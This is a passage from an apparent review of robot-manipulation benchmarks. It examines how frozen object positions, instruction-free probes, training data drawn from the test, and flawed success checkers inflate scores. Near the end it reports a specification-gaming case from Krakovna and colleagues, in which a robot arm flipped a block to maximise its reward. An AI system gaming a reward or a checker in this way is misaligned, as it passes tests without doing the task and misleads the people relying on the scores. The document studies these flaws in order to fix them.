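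Varying position matters less in a suite whose tasks differ by object than in one whose tasks differ by location. Allada and colleagues accept this, but call the frozen positions a defect because they contradict the benchmark's task files. The shipped positions don't exactly match the task files in the other suites either. In Spatial and Goal, their average spread is wider than the side of the declared region, so some objects must start outside it.

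To find out whether the frozen positions matter, Allada and colleagues took one task, putting a can of alphabet soup in the basket, and drew new positions for the can from the declared region. They changed nothing else in the starting states. They then ran one pick-and-place program with three different sources of target positions:

| Source of positions | Shipped states | Redrawn states |
|---|---|---|
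| Lookup by task number | 25/30 | 10/30 |
| True positions, read once at the start | 10/10 | 30/30 |
| A learned predictor | 19/30 | 13/30 |

The lookup script failed 17 scenes it had passed before and passed 2 it had failed, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0007). The script with true positions used the same motion program and passed all 30 new scenes, including the 20 where the lookup script failed. This rules out the simplest objection, that the new scenes were just harder for the arm.

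The learned predictor lost 10 scenes and gained 4, which is too small a change to be sure of (p = 0.18). Even a larger drop would not have shown that it had memorised the old positions, because a predictor can do worse on unfamiliar positions for other reasons.

The lookup script also failed five times on the shipped states, where the can never moved, probably because the script aims for the basket's average position. Gripper tolerance would explain the ten redrawn scenes it passed. About a third of a 5 cm square lies within 1.6 cm of its centre, so a gripper that tolerates errors of roughly that size would pass about a third of the time.

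Allada and colleagues tested this tolerance more directly by shifting the point where the lookup script grasps. Each of ten trials per task used one random direction at every distance:

| Shift of the grasp point | 0 cm | 1 cm | 2 cm | 4 cm | 8 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup task | 6/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| A second LIBERO-Object task | 10/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |

The results do not establish that the gripper tolerates errors of 1 or 2 cm. One run in the second task failed at 1 cm, and ten trials are too few to show that a small shift is harmless, so Allada and colleagues decline to give a tolerance figure. They tested only one starting state per direction, so the data cannot show which directions are worst.

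Predicting a script's behaviour from placement geometry requires knowing how far a target can shift without changing the outcome of a run. Suppose shifting every target by up to δ never changed the outcome, and every relevant object had a placement radius of at most δ. A lookup script would then get exactly the same score as a script with the true positions. For a δ between about 1.17 and 1.49 cm, one stored point would cover the target in every LIBERO-Object task but no movable target in the other suites. Nobody has shown that a real gripper's tolerance falls in that range.

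The causal result therefore covers only one task, one motion program and 30 scenes that the researchers made themselves. Allada and colleagues say they have not shown that any trained policy exploits the frozen positions.

### Do trained policies rely on fixed positions?

Jiang and colleagues provide some evidence by changing the starting scenes for trained policies. In CALVIN, the coloured blocks can start anywhere within a range during training, but the usual test always starts them in the same places. When Jiang and colleagues drew new block positions from the training range, the average number of tasks completed out of five fell from 4.17 to 3.14 for X-VLA, by 0.75 for GR-1 and by 0.50 for RoboFlamingo. Drawing new sequences of tasks instead changed the averages by at most 0.11, so the new block positions caused the drops. Some CALVIN tasks, such as opening a drawer, don't involve moving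 blocks, so the effect on tasks that do was probably larger than the drops in these averages.

Allada and colleagues found no such effect in LIBERO, where new starting states from the benchmark's own generator changed the success rates of three policies by less than one percentage point. If the new states covered the full declared regions in LIBERO-Object, this is good evidence that the policies did not depend on frozen positions. But if the generator produces the narrow spread, the new states would be narrowly spread too. They don't trace the cause, so either is possible.

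*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) takes a stronger view, concluding from tests with altered objects, positions and instructions that LIBERO scores above 90% largely reflect rote memorisation. Jiang and colleagues object that these changes go beyond the training data, so a drop in score may only show that a policy generalises poorly. Some of the altered tasks are also faulty. Chen and colleagues found one in which the instruction is to turn on the stove but the checker requires it to be off.

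Frozen object positions explain at most part of the high LIBERO scores. Small learned models with no language input also do well on the other suites, where the objects move.

### The scripted expert as a positive control

Testers can use a scripted expert to check whether a changed scene is still solvable. Belov, Erkhov and colleagues (2026) did this in *WasserMan* for a simulated underwater robot. In one task, opening a hatch, a trained Diffusion Policy succeeded in every test with the hatch in its usual place. When they moved the hatch 4 cm to either side, the policy failed in all 90 attempts in each direction, while the scripted expert opened the hatch in all 30 starting scenes on both sides.

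The expert's success shows that the task was still possible under the same rules with the hatch in its new position. Without that result, someone could have blamed the policy's failure on the hatch being out of reach or badly simulated. The result doesn't explain why the policy failed, but it may have failed because the hatch was in the same place in every training demonstration.

Another of their tests suggests that the policy did not need to see its own scene. Belov and colleagues swapped the camera images between pairs of simultaneous runs, and the policy still opened the hatch in all 90 attempts. When they froze the camera on its first image, it failed every time. The policy needed the image to change, perhaps as a sign of how far the task had progressed. On a second task, turning a valve, every attempt failed when they swapped the images.

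An expert's failure is much harder to interpret. When Belov and colleagues added a delay to the motors, the expert opened the hatch in only 16 of 30 scenes, while the policy still succeeded every time. They therefore treat the expert's success as proof that a scene is solvable, but don't take its failure as evidence that the scene is unsolvable.

RoboTwin 2.0, by contrast, drops every seed on which its expert fails, and this filter removes some solvable scenes. Zhou and colleagues looked at 22 seeds that RoboTwin had skipped on a task where the robot puts a can in a basket. In 16 of them, the simulator had wrongly detected that the can and the thin wall of the basket overlapped, and had thrown an object at high speed. They replayed the same expert motions with a limit on how fast the simulator could push objects apart, and 13 of the 22 passed.

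The filter doesn't protect policies from the same fault, because a policy puts the can down in a slightly different place from the expert, and the simulator may throw it out even though the expert's can stayed put. On the seeds the filter kept, LingBot-VA, a learned policy, failed 23 times on this task. The simulator had thrown the can in 21 of those failures, and 18 of the 23 passed when replayed with the limit.

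Because of the filter, the expert's success rate on the remaining scenes is 100% by design, so it carries no information. The share of seeds that the benchmark skipped would be more useful to report, and publishing it would take no extra work.

The filter also cannot show that the checker is sound, as the mouse in mid-air illustrated. The checkers that Song and colleagues repaired still accepted 1,233 expert episodes, so the expert's runs gave no way to tell the faulty code from the repaired code.

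An expert and the checker can also have the same mistake. Chen and colleagues describe a RoboTwin task in which the instruction is to put a shoe on a mat. The expert always places it with the toe pointing left, and the checker requires that direction, although the instruction never mentions it. The expert passes every time, while a policy that puts the shoe down facing right fails.

The expert gets its positions from the simulator, so its success doesn't show that a policy could find the same information in the camera images. For example, a script that reads a block's height directly would not be affected by the single-camera problem in SimplerEnv's stacking task.

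## How high can a policy score without the ability being tested?

A fixed script can show that a scene needs no perception or feedback. Researchers can test whether a benchmark requires another ability, such as understanding language, by building a policy that lacks it and seeing how high it scores. LIBERO is an obvious benchmark to test this way. Each task comes with a written instruction and large VLAs hold the top scores, so people often take a high score to mean that a policy understands instructions and generalises broadly.

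### A probe with no language encoder

For their June 2026 audit of five benchmarks, Jiang and colleagues built a deliberately small policy called a probe. It has about 90 million parameters, while many VLAs have billions. It combines DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, with a small network that outputs actions, and it had no large-scale training on robot data. The probe uses a stored code for the task instead of the instruction. This code is a list of numbers that starts out random and changes during training. It identifies the task but contains nothing about what "bowl" or "stove" means.

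This substitution works because LIBERO, CALVIN and RoboTwin 2.0 take their instructions from fixed public lists. CALVIN phrases each task in several ways, and the probe uses the same code for all of them. The table gives the probe's scores next to those of a widely cited VLA and the best published results at the time:

| Benchmark | Probe | Widely cited VLA | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 99.0% | 84.7% (OpenVLA) | 99.8% |
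| LIBERO-Object | 100.0% | 88.4% (OpenVLA) | 100.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.8% | 79.2% (OpenVLA) | 99.5% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.4% | 53.7% (OpenVLA) | 98.8% |
| CALVIN, unseen table (tasks out of 5) | 3.24 | 2.48 (RoboFlamingo) | 4.78 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | 59.4% | 72.8% (X-VLA) | 96.1% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 49.6% (GR00T-N1) | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv | 0.0% | 95.8% (X-VLA) | 97.9% |

On three of the four LIBERO suites, the probe's best saved checkpoints come within one percentage point of the best published results. Its final checkpoints scored 98.2%, 99.4%, 94.8% and 88.0%, about 5 points below the best published result on Goal and 11 below on Long. The published scores may also have benefited from similar checkpoint selection.

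The probe also differs between benchmarks. On RoboCasa, Jiang and colleagues used a smaller image encoder and trained a separate model for each task. On SimplerEnv, the standard training data has no short list of instructions, so the probe received the text through a pretrained language encoder. Its score of 0% therefore does not show whether a policy can succeed on SimplerEnv without language.

Even the probe is much larger than LIBERO requires. In *MINERVA*, Sendai, Matsushima and Iwasawa (2026) trained a single policy with task codes on all 40 tasks in the four suites. With 0.54 million parameters and no pretrained components, it averaged 95.1%. The average fell to 88.6% with 0.24 million parameters and to 68.3% with 0.09 million. The 0.24-million version still solved 95.2% of Spatial but only 73.0% of Long, so the longer tasks seem to require something that the shorter ones don't.

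Small differences near the top of the LIBERO table mean little. From the published averages, Jiang and colleagues could prove statistical significance for only 19.8% of claimed new records.

### What one counterexample proves

Under the strict standard described earlier, a high score does not count as evidence of an ability if even one policy without that ability scores high. The probe scores high on LIBERO without understanding language, so a high score there does not count as evidence of language understanding, although other high scorers may still have it.

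Most readers probably want to know something less absolute, which is how far a high score should change their opinion of a policy. Bayes' rule gives the form of the answer:

```
odds of ability after seeing the score =
    odds before × P(score | ability) / P(score | no ability)
```

If policies without the ability reach 98% about as often as policies with it, the ratio is close to 1 and the score is almost no evidence of the ability. A single exception shows that the probability of such a score without the ability isn't zero, but not how large it is, particularly as Jiang and colleagues tuned their probe to score as high as possible. The MINERVA results are more useful because they suggest that high LIBERO scores are not hard to get without language. Sendai and colleagues varied many design choices in a policy of about one million parameters, and most of them changed the average score by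 less than the roughly one-point variation between training runs.

A low probe score is weaker evidence that a benchmark does test language understanding. Besides lacking language, the probe is small and has no robot pretraining, and any of these could explain its poor result on RoboTwin 2.0. *CogACT2* (2026) reports that its 2.4-billion-parameter VLA scored an average of 95.3% on RoboTwin 2.0 but only 61.2% on RoboTwin-Instr, a new test of generalisation and instruction understanding. So a benchmark on which the probe does badly can still overstate how well a policy follows instructions.

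### Where the instruction matters

A task code still tells the policy which task to do. *LangForce* (2026) tested whether LIBERO requires even that information by comparing a standard VLA with a version that received only images. *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) removed the instruction from a system that looks up similar moments in recorded demonstrations and reuses their actions.

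| System | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VLA | 97.8% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 92.0% |
| VLA with images only | 90.2% | 99.6% | 9.8% | 86.0% |
| Demonstration lookup | 88.0% | 99.8% | 97.6% | 81.4% |
| Lookup without the instruction | 77.6% | 99.6% | 8.8% | 72.4% |

The ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal share one scene, so a policy without an instruction has to guess, and both systems succeed in about one in ten attempts. In the other suites, the scene usually shows which task to do. A policy can solve LIBERO-Object without an instruction, and in LIBERO-Goal it only needs to know which of ten familiar tasks to do.

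A policy may still use a cue it doesn't need. Sendai and colleagues took a trained policy that scored 96.75% and swapped the task codes within each suite, changing nothing else. Its success rate fell to 6.5%. When they gave it the first task's code every time, it scored 10.0% on Spatial, although the layout there is enough to identify the right task.

VLAs differ in how much they rely on the instruction. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested policies on LIBERO scenes in which the layout pointed to one task and the instruction to another. One training recipe produced a policy that ignored the instruction when the layout predicted the task. Another produced a policy that still gave the instruction some weight but failed in two fifths of its episodes when the layout and instruction conflicted. Both kinds of policy can do well on the ordinary test, where the layout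 and instruction always agree.

Designers can remove this shortcut by making the same scene compatible with many instructions. *MESA* (2026), a benchmark with widely varying objects and placements, checked that its tasks depend on language by giving π0.5 a random instruction from the benchmark. The policy succeeded only when it happened to attempt the right task.

### Drawing new test scenes

Jiang and colleagues also asked whether policies have adapted too closely to the test. They distinguish between fitting the particular starting scenes in the test set and fitting the narrow range of conditions those scenes come from. Testing on new scenes from the same range checks for the first problem, and testing on scenes from the wider range seen in training checks for the second.

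The fresh LIBERO starting states test whether a policy has memorised the stored ones. Using them changed the scores of three policies by less than a percentage point, across 10,000 rollouts each, so those policies had evidently not memorised the stored states. The result doesn't show how they would cope with a wider range of starting states.

The new block positions in CALVIN test for the second problem. They lowered the averages given earlier and also the share of sequences in which a policy completed all five tasks. That share fell from 71% to 46% for X-VLA, from 43% to 30% for GR-1, and from 21% to 15% for RoboFlamingo. The blocks had varied over this range during training, so a lack of varied examples is a poor explanation for these drops.

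Jiang and colleagues conclude that the policies had overfitted to the narrow test conditions, and note that the newer policies lost more. But the three policies' scores fell by similar proportions of their original averages (25%, 23% and 21%). The new positions may be harder for any policy, for example because a block is more awkward to reach. Running a scripted expert with the true positions on both sets of scenes would help settle this.

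When the instruction for SimplerEnv's block-stacking task was changed from green on yellow to yellow on green, CogACT-Base fell from 20.8% to 9.7% and InternVLA-M1 from 25.3% to 16.0%. The training data includes both orders, with 41 demonstrations of green on yellow and 30 of yellow on green. X-VLA and Dexbotic, which scored higher on the official scenes, showed no clear change, but they were the two that did much worse when the blocks started on top of other blocks.

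### Training data from next to the test

The difficult part of SimplerEnv is controlling a simulated robot after training on recordings of a physical one. But its rules don't say where the training data must come from, so a developer can avoid this difficulty by training on demonstrations recorded in the simulator.

Jiang and colleagues did this for all four tasks on the simulated WidowX arm. Each task has 24 official starting states. They used a scripted expert to record 120 successful demonstrations per task, five around each official state, shifting the objects by about 2.5 mm and turning them by up to 15 degrees. They then trained a separate 22-million-parameter policy for each task, with no robot pretraining.

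The four small policies together succeeded in 91 of 96 official trials, or 94.8%. The reported score for X-VLA, which has 900 million parameters and broad training on real and simulated robots, was 92 of 96, or 95.8%. Jiang and colleagues say they adjusted the demonstration generator to get a high score on these scenes. The small policies were therefore in effect trained for the test, and 94.8% is not a fair estimate of how well the method works. It shows only that a policy can reach such a score without transferring anything from real recordings to simulation.

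The 90-million-parameter probe scored 0% on this same benchmark, but that result did not show that SimplerEnv has no shortcut. The main difference was the training data, so a larger or better probe would not necessarily have found the problem. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark either restrict the training data or require developers to report how close that data is to the test.

### Changing the objects, the layout or the words

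Two variants of LIBERO, both from October 2025, take a more direct approach and change the tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* varies the appearance of objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings. In one test, its developers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, and the robot still reached for where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot made almost the same movements as before.

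The headline drop from above 90% to 0% occurs only with some types of change. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) averages the original results for π0.5 by type of change. The policy scored 95.8% with reworded instructions and 96.0% with altered objects, but 20.8% when objects swapped places and 0.75% when the task changed.

The other variant has 10,030 altered tasks covering seven kinds of change. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that scores about 97% on the original tasks, before and after further training on more than 20,000 demonstrations from varied scenes. Sendai and colleagues later ran their one-million-parameter policy on a sample of the same benchmark:

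| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | After varied training | MINERVA, 0.99M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 55.6% | 92.8% | 18.5% |
| Robot's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% | 60.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% | 96.7% |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | 2.2% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | 4.7% |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | 60.0% |
| Extra or moved objects | 68.7% | 77.6% | 52–62% |

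The policy that scored best on reworded instructions cannot process language. Sendai and colleagues gave it the original task code however the instruction was worded, so rewording did not affect its input. A VLA that ignores its instructions would also do well on this test, because rewording would not change its actions.

Fei and colleagues suspected that OpenVLA-OFT was ignoring its instructions, so they tested it with blank ones. Its score on LIBERO-Object hardly changed, and they report a significant drop only on LIBERO-Long. The lack of a significant drop on LIBERO-Goal is puzzling, because a policy without an instruction should have to guess the task there. A second test is more convincing. They kept the scene but asked for a different object in it, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original task.

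Jiang and colleagues object that a drop on inputs from outside the training data may reflect poor generalisation instead of a shortcut, and the table partly supports them. Varied training raised OpenVLA-OFT's score under camera changes from 55.6% to 92.8%, so much of that weakness came from a lack of examples. Varied training helped far less with changes in the robot's starting pose.

The objection is about how to interpret the drops, and Jiang and colleagues accept that the drops matter. They cite both variants as evidence that a high score on a narrow test doesn't carry over to more varied scenes. Either explanation undermines the reading of 97% on LIBERO as a sign of broad ability. A robot's behavior when it fails can also be more informative than its score. If it reaches for a bottle that isn't there, it isn't checking where the bottle is, whatever the cause.

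### Passing the altered tests

A policy can also pass an altered test by reusing recorded motions. The lookup system that Grachev and colleagues built stores about 137,000 moments from LIBERO's 1,693 demonstrations. At each step it finds the 13 stored moments most similar to the current one, taking no more than one from each demonstration. It compares images, joint readings, the instruction, the time and recent history, then averages the actions that followed in the recordings:

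```
action = sum over matches i of  w_i × (recorded action of i)
w_i is proportional to exp( −distance_i / T )
```

Here T controls how strongly the average favours the closest matches. The system doesn't learn a policy, but it uses a pretrained image encoder to judge similarity. When it compares raw pixels instead, its LIBERO score falls from 91.7% to 57.2%.

On 420 of the altered tasks in LIBERO-Plus, the lookup system scored 82.4%, beating seven of the nine VLAs in the comparison. Its score also fell the least from ordinary LIBERO. X-VLA's, for instance, fell from 94.5% to 64.5%. Grachev and colleagues explain that most changes in LIBERO-Plus alter what the robot sees or reads but leave the required motion much the same, so the old recordings still work. They don't expect this to hold when a task needs a new motion, and they leave tests with new object placements to future work.

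LIBERO-PRO's position and task changes are harder to pass this way, and scores on them have risen more slowly. *CogACT2* reports 99.4% on LIBERO, 94.6% on LIBERO-Plus and 63.2% on LIBERO-PRO. The version of the model tested in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* learned robot control only from LIBERO's own tasks and scored about 57% on both position and task changes. It did worse than π0.5 on reworded instructions (73.3%) and altered objects (60.2%), so which of the two ranks higher depends on the type of change.

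*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) later tested OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6-Astra on LIBERO-PRO and two longer-task variants of LIBERO. Before the test, the model studied the training demonstrations for each task and wrote itself notes and reusable code. It was then allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps. Its success rates came close to the maximum on all three, so most of LIBERO-PRO is clearly solvable. But the benefit of studying demonstrations shrank as the test tasks moved further from them, and the next benchmark the researchers propose provides no demonstrations of its tasks.

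## What kinds of error let a success check accept unfinished work?

The small policy with no language encoder put the soup in the basket, so the checker correctly accepted the run. In a phantom success, the checker accepts a run even though the robot has not finished the task.

Song and colleagues confirmed 61 defects in the success checkers of RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo, in 49 of the 142 tasks they audited. They counted a defect only if they could show a scene that a robot could produce and in which the verdict was plainly wrong. This excluded scenes such as an object hanging in mid-air where a test program had placed it.

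Song and colleagues sort the defects into five causes, based on where the checker departs from the instruction, and give each defect one primary cause. A checker measures something about the scene, tests conditions on the measurements, and determines when the verdict becomes final, so it can measure the wrong thing, test the wrong conditions, or decide too early.

### Missing condition

In RoboTwin's "shake bottle" task, the robot is supposed to shake a bottle, but the checker returns true once the bottle is 3 cm above the table and doesn't test whether it moves after that. The episode also ends at the first accepted step, so every successful run stops before much shaking could happen.

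The omission is understandable. The checker receives one simulator state at a time, and no single position of the bottle shows whether the robot has shaken it. Wan and colleagues distinguish checks on the final state from checks on the whole trajectory, and shaking needs the second sort. A rule for it might look like this, with a number of reversals, k, that the designer would have to choose:

```
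shaken = bottle is more than 3 cm above the table
         and, while it is up there, its motion
         reverses direction at least k times
```

Other missing conditions would have been easy to test. RoboTwin's "adjust bottle" checker doesn't check the bottle's orientation, and a stack of blocks that should be at the centre of the table also passes when it is elsewhere. Missing conditions are the most common cause, accounting for 17 of the 61 defects.

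### Proxy signal

A proxy signal is a quantity that stands in for the one the instruction is about. The mouse that RoboTwin accepted 21 cm above its stand is the standard case. Zhou and colleagues give the benchmark's physics step as 4 ms, and one action from a policy lasts for tens of these steps. The false pass happens within the first of them:

1. The test program sends the command "open" to the gripper that holds the mouse. The other gripper's last command was already "open".
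2. The benchmark stores the new command and passes it to the simulated motors as a target.
3. The simulator advances by 4 ms. The fingers have barely begun to move and still press on the mouse.
4. The checker runs. The mouse is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally, and both stored commands are above 0.8, so the checker returns true.
5. The evaluator records a success and ends the episode.

A finger moving at 10 cm/s would travel 0.4 mm in one 4 ms physics step. Even if the mouse had come free immediately, it would have needed about 0.2 seconds, or about 50 steps, to fall 21 cm.

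To fix this, Song and colleagues measure whether the fingers exert any force on the mouse. With that measurement alone, the checker would return true on the first step after the mouse left the fingers, when it was still almost 21 cm up. They also require the conditions to hold for a full second, by which time the mouse has landed somewhere.

The same stored command also causes the checker to reject finished work. RoboTwin counts a gripper as closed only if the command is below 0.2, so it rejects a finished grasp when a policy holds the object firmly with a command of 0.3. Song and colleagues attribute nine phantom successes and six silent failures in RoboTwin to the gripper command.

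In three RoboTwin tasks that involve pressing something, such as a bell or a stapler, the checker tests for a contact point between the gripper and the object. The simulator can report a contact point across an air gap of up to 2 cm, so a gripper that stops just above the bell can pass without touching it.

### Loose geometry

In RoboCasa365, a straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside the cup. Many of the benchmark's defects come from shared helper functions for placement, which test only whether two objects touch and how far apart they are horizontally. The straw touches the cup and lies close to its centre, so it passes. Fruit beside an overturned colander counts as in the colander for much the same reason.

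When a shared helper's tolerance is too loose, every task that calls it has the same fault, though sharing the code also makes the fault easier to fix. Eight of the ten loose-geometry defects are in RoboCasa365, and the other two are in RoboDojo.

Loose geometry and a missing condition can be hard to tell apart. The same defect could be described as a region for "inside" that is too wide or as a missing test of depth. The split between the ten defects here and the 17 above therefore depends partly on judgement, though both kinds make a checker accept too much.

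Some tolerances have no correct value. RoboTwin's "scan object" task requires the scanner and the object to line up within a set distance that isn't in the instruction. Chen and colleagues therefore rescored the task over a range of tolerances, and found that the choice of tolerance can change which policy ranks first.

### Transient success

A checker that measures the right things and tests the right conditions can still accept a scene that is about to collapse. In RoboTwin's "stack blocks three", Song and colleagues built a stack in which each block overhung the one below by an amount within the tolerance, and the checker returned true. Within 60 ms (15 physics steps), the stack was falling and the checker returned false, but the benchmark had already recorded a success.

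A little statics shows how each pair can be acceptable while the stack isn't. Take three identical blocks with sides of length L, each shifted by x in the same direction relative to the block below:

```
top block on middle block:    stable if x < L/2
top two blocks on the bottom: their joint centre of mass is
                              shifted by (x + 2x)/2 = 1.5x,
                              so stable only if x < L/3
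```

For any shift between L/3 and L/2, the top block would rest safely on the middle one if the middle one didn't move, but the upper two together tip off the bottom block. A checker that compares blocks only in pairs needs either a tolerance below L/3 or a short wait before it checks.

Some benchmarks require the robot to be still. One task in *Table-Top 2 Finger Gripper Tasks*, a documentation page for another simulated benchmark, ManiSkill, requires an object to be within 2.5 cm of a goal point and the robot's joints to be almost stationary. That works well while the gripper is holding the object, but it would not catch the toppling blocks, because an arm can be still while the stack it has just released falls.

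Early timing is the primary cause of only three defects. That count probably understates the problem, because the first-success rule applies to every task, and any task can end at a moment when its check passes by chance.

### Unstated requirement

The fifth cause makes a checker reject finished work. One RoboDojo task uses a tile with the digit 8, which looks the same either way up, and nothing in the instruction specifies the tile's rotation. The checker still returns false if the robot places the tile rotated by a half turn, because the code compares its orientation with a stored one and counts the difference as a 180-degree error. A tape measure and a tile with an operator sign have the same problem.

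No policy could get this right from the image, because the difference isn't visible there. A policy could still pass by copying the motion from the demonstrations if the tile always started in the same orientation. All nine of RoboDojo's silent failures come from requirements like this.

Song and colleagues repair such checkers by removing every condition that the instruction doesn't mention. Taken literally, this rule would also remove their own requirement that success last for a second. People evidently assume some conditions without stating them, such as that an object put on a stand should stay there. Chen and colleagues object to RoboTwin's "rotate QR code" checker because it requires the robot to set the card down and let go, which the instruction never asks for. Many people would expect the robot to do that anyway, so this case is less clear than the digit 8.

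### Why the cause usually fixes the direction

Sorted by cause and direction, the 61 defects look like this:

| Cause | Direction | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboCasa365 | RoboDojo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | Phantom success | 10 | 7 | 0 | 17 |
| Loose geometry | Phantom success | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Transient success | Phantom success | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Proxy signal | Phantom success | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
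| Proxy signal | Silent failure | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Unstated requirement | Silent failure | 5 | 1 | 9 | 15 |
| All causes | Phantom success | 20 | 17 | 3 | 40 |
| All causes | Silent failure | 11 | 1 | 9 | 21 |

Most of this pattern is plain logic. Suppose an instruction requires A and B:

```
missing condition:      A               accepts too much
unstated requirement:   A and B and C   accepts too little
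proxy signal:           A and B*        can do either
```

Each condition in a success check can only narrow the set of scenes it accepts, so leaving one out can let unfinished work pass. Loose geometry weakens a condition, which has the same effect as dropping part of it. Under the first-success rule, a scene that meets the conditions only briefly still counts as a success, and each extra moment at which the checker runs is another chance to pass. A check that tests a proxy, B*, instead of the real condition, B, can accept unfinished work or reject finished work, because B* is sometimes true when B is false and sometimes false when B is true.

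This is also partly a matter of definition. Song and colleagues define loose geometry as a region that is too large, so a region that is too small counts as a different kind of error.

One checker can be both too lenient and too strict. Song and colleagues found that the checker for "Adjust bottle" ignores the bottle's orientation. Chen and colleagues found that it also restricts how far left or right the bottle may end up, which their instruction didn't mention. Fixing only one of these faults would move the success rate in one direction and leave the other error in place.

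The table counts flaws in the code, not rollouts with a wrong verdict. The share of those rollouts depends on how often policies reach the affected scenes. People often suspect that simulated benchmarks accept too many rollouts as successes, and the table shows that this suspicion fits RoboCasa365 far better than RoboDojo.

### Success by accident

Chen and colleagues describe a pass that does not fit neatly into these five causes. In RoboTwin's "put bottles dustbin" task, the robot is told to pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin. They tested a version of π0.5 that reuses earlier computations to run faster. In one rollout, the robot knocked the bottle off the table without ever grasping it. The bottle rolled into the region that the checker accepts, so the run counted as a success.

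The bottle ended up in the bin, as instructed, so a photograph of it there would not show that anything had gone wrong, whereas one of the mouse in mid-air shows an unfinished job. The bottle error could still be called a missing condition, since the code tests neither the grasp nor the release.

To fix the checker, Chen and colleagues measured how long a bottle takes to fall into the bin from near the table's edge, which was 250 ms. They then required the gripper to have been directly above the accepted region at some point in the 250 ms before the bottle entered it. This rejects the knocked bottle, but the gripper's position is also a proxy. A robot that knocked the bottle in while its gripper swung over the bin could still pass, and one that tossed the bottle in from the side would fail.

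A task from VLABench, another simulated benchmark with written instructions, has a similar weakness. The robot has to take a drink out of a fridge, but the checker requires only that the drink leave the fridge, so an attempt counts as a success even if the robot drops the juice carton on the way out.

A robot can also get credit without doing the task if the scene starts with the task already complete, as in RoboCasa's ArrangeDrinkware, but that error is in the code that builds the scene.

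### Instructions that disagree with the checker

Nine of the 22 bugs Chen and colleagues list are disagreements between the instruction, the demonstrations and the checker. In six, the instruction leaves out something the checker requires. These six largely overlap with the unstated requirements above. In the other three, the instruction asks for one action and the demonstrations show another. The table includes one of the omissions, Handover Block, and all three conflicts. In the two bread tasks, only some instructions have the problem.

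| Task | Instruction | Demonstration | What the checker tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover Block (RoboTwin) | Grab the red block with the left arm | The left arm passes the block to the right arm, which puts it on a pad | Block on the pad, right gripper open |
| Place Bread Skillet (RoboTwin) | Carry the bread with the left arm | The right arm carries it | Not which arm the robot used |
| Place Bread Basket (RoboTwin) | Grasp adjacent pieces with both arms | One arm does the work | Final positions of the bread |
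| Select Painting (VLABench) | Grasp a painting | The robot presses a button | The button press |

The demonstration passes in all four cases, so a policy that copies its training data and ignores the instruction will do well. A policy that follows the instruction will fail Handover Block and Select Painting, and it gains nothing in the bread tasks by using the correct arm or arms. This is worse than the earlier language problem in LIBERO, which lets a policy succeed without understanding the instruction, because these tasks can penalise a policy that does understand it.

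Someone repairing such a task has to decide whether the instruction or the checker is wrong. For Handover Block, Chen and colleagues changed the checker to match the instruction, so that a grasp is enough when the instruction asks only for a grasp. This makes the verdict fair, but the task no longer tests a handover, which was presumably its purpose. For "blocks ranking size", they rewrote the instruction to state the full ordering rule. Rewriting the instruction looks like the better choice for Handover Block too, since it would keep the harder skill in the benchmark.

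### Do only outcomes matter?

There are good reasons to check only the result, such as whether the bottle is in the bin, because checks on how a robot does a task easily turn into unstated requirements. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* that a robot often has to push a book to the edge of a table before picking it up. A checker that allowed no pushing would fail a sensible solution. Penalising every contact with other objects has the same drawback, because a robot in a crowded cupboard may have to move things aside.

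Many apparent disputes about how a robot does a task are really about badly described outcomes. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the block over. A fuller description of the outcome would exclude this by requiring the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Neither condition specifies how the robot should move. Someone who cares only about outcomes should object just as strongly to a mouse in mid-air, a straw lying across a cup or a toppling stack.

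Some instructions ask for an action that leaves no trace in the final scene, so a check on that scene cannot test whether the robot did it. For example, a shaken bottle can end up exactly where an unshaken one would. The final scene also may not show whether the robot used its left arm or passed a block from one hand to the other. In these tasks, how the robot acts is all or part of what the instruction asks for.

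A success check can also miss damage. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took rollouts that existing benchmarks had scored and checked them against safety conditions, such as not using excessive force or disturbing objects that weren't part of the task. Between 38% and 56% of the successful rollouts on RoboCasa365 broke at least one condition that applied to them. How serious this is depends on how strict the conditions are, and most of these robots may still have finished the job, but the person who gave the instruction would want to know about the violations.

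In a real kitchen, a burst carton is an outcome, so a check that looks only at outcomes could catch it. In a simulator that doesn't model bursting, a dropped carton looks the same as one that the robot set down gently. A rule against dropping things then stands in for the outcome that the simulator can't represent.

Rasouli and colleagues build such rules into the scoring of BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark of household chores. The original score, Q, is the share of goals met at the end. They propose two alternatives:

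```
Q   = (sum of g) / N
sQ  = (sum of g × p × h) / N
seQ = (sum of g × p × h + sum of s) / (N + M)
```

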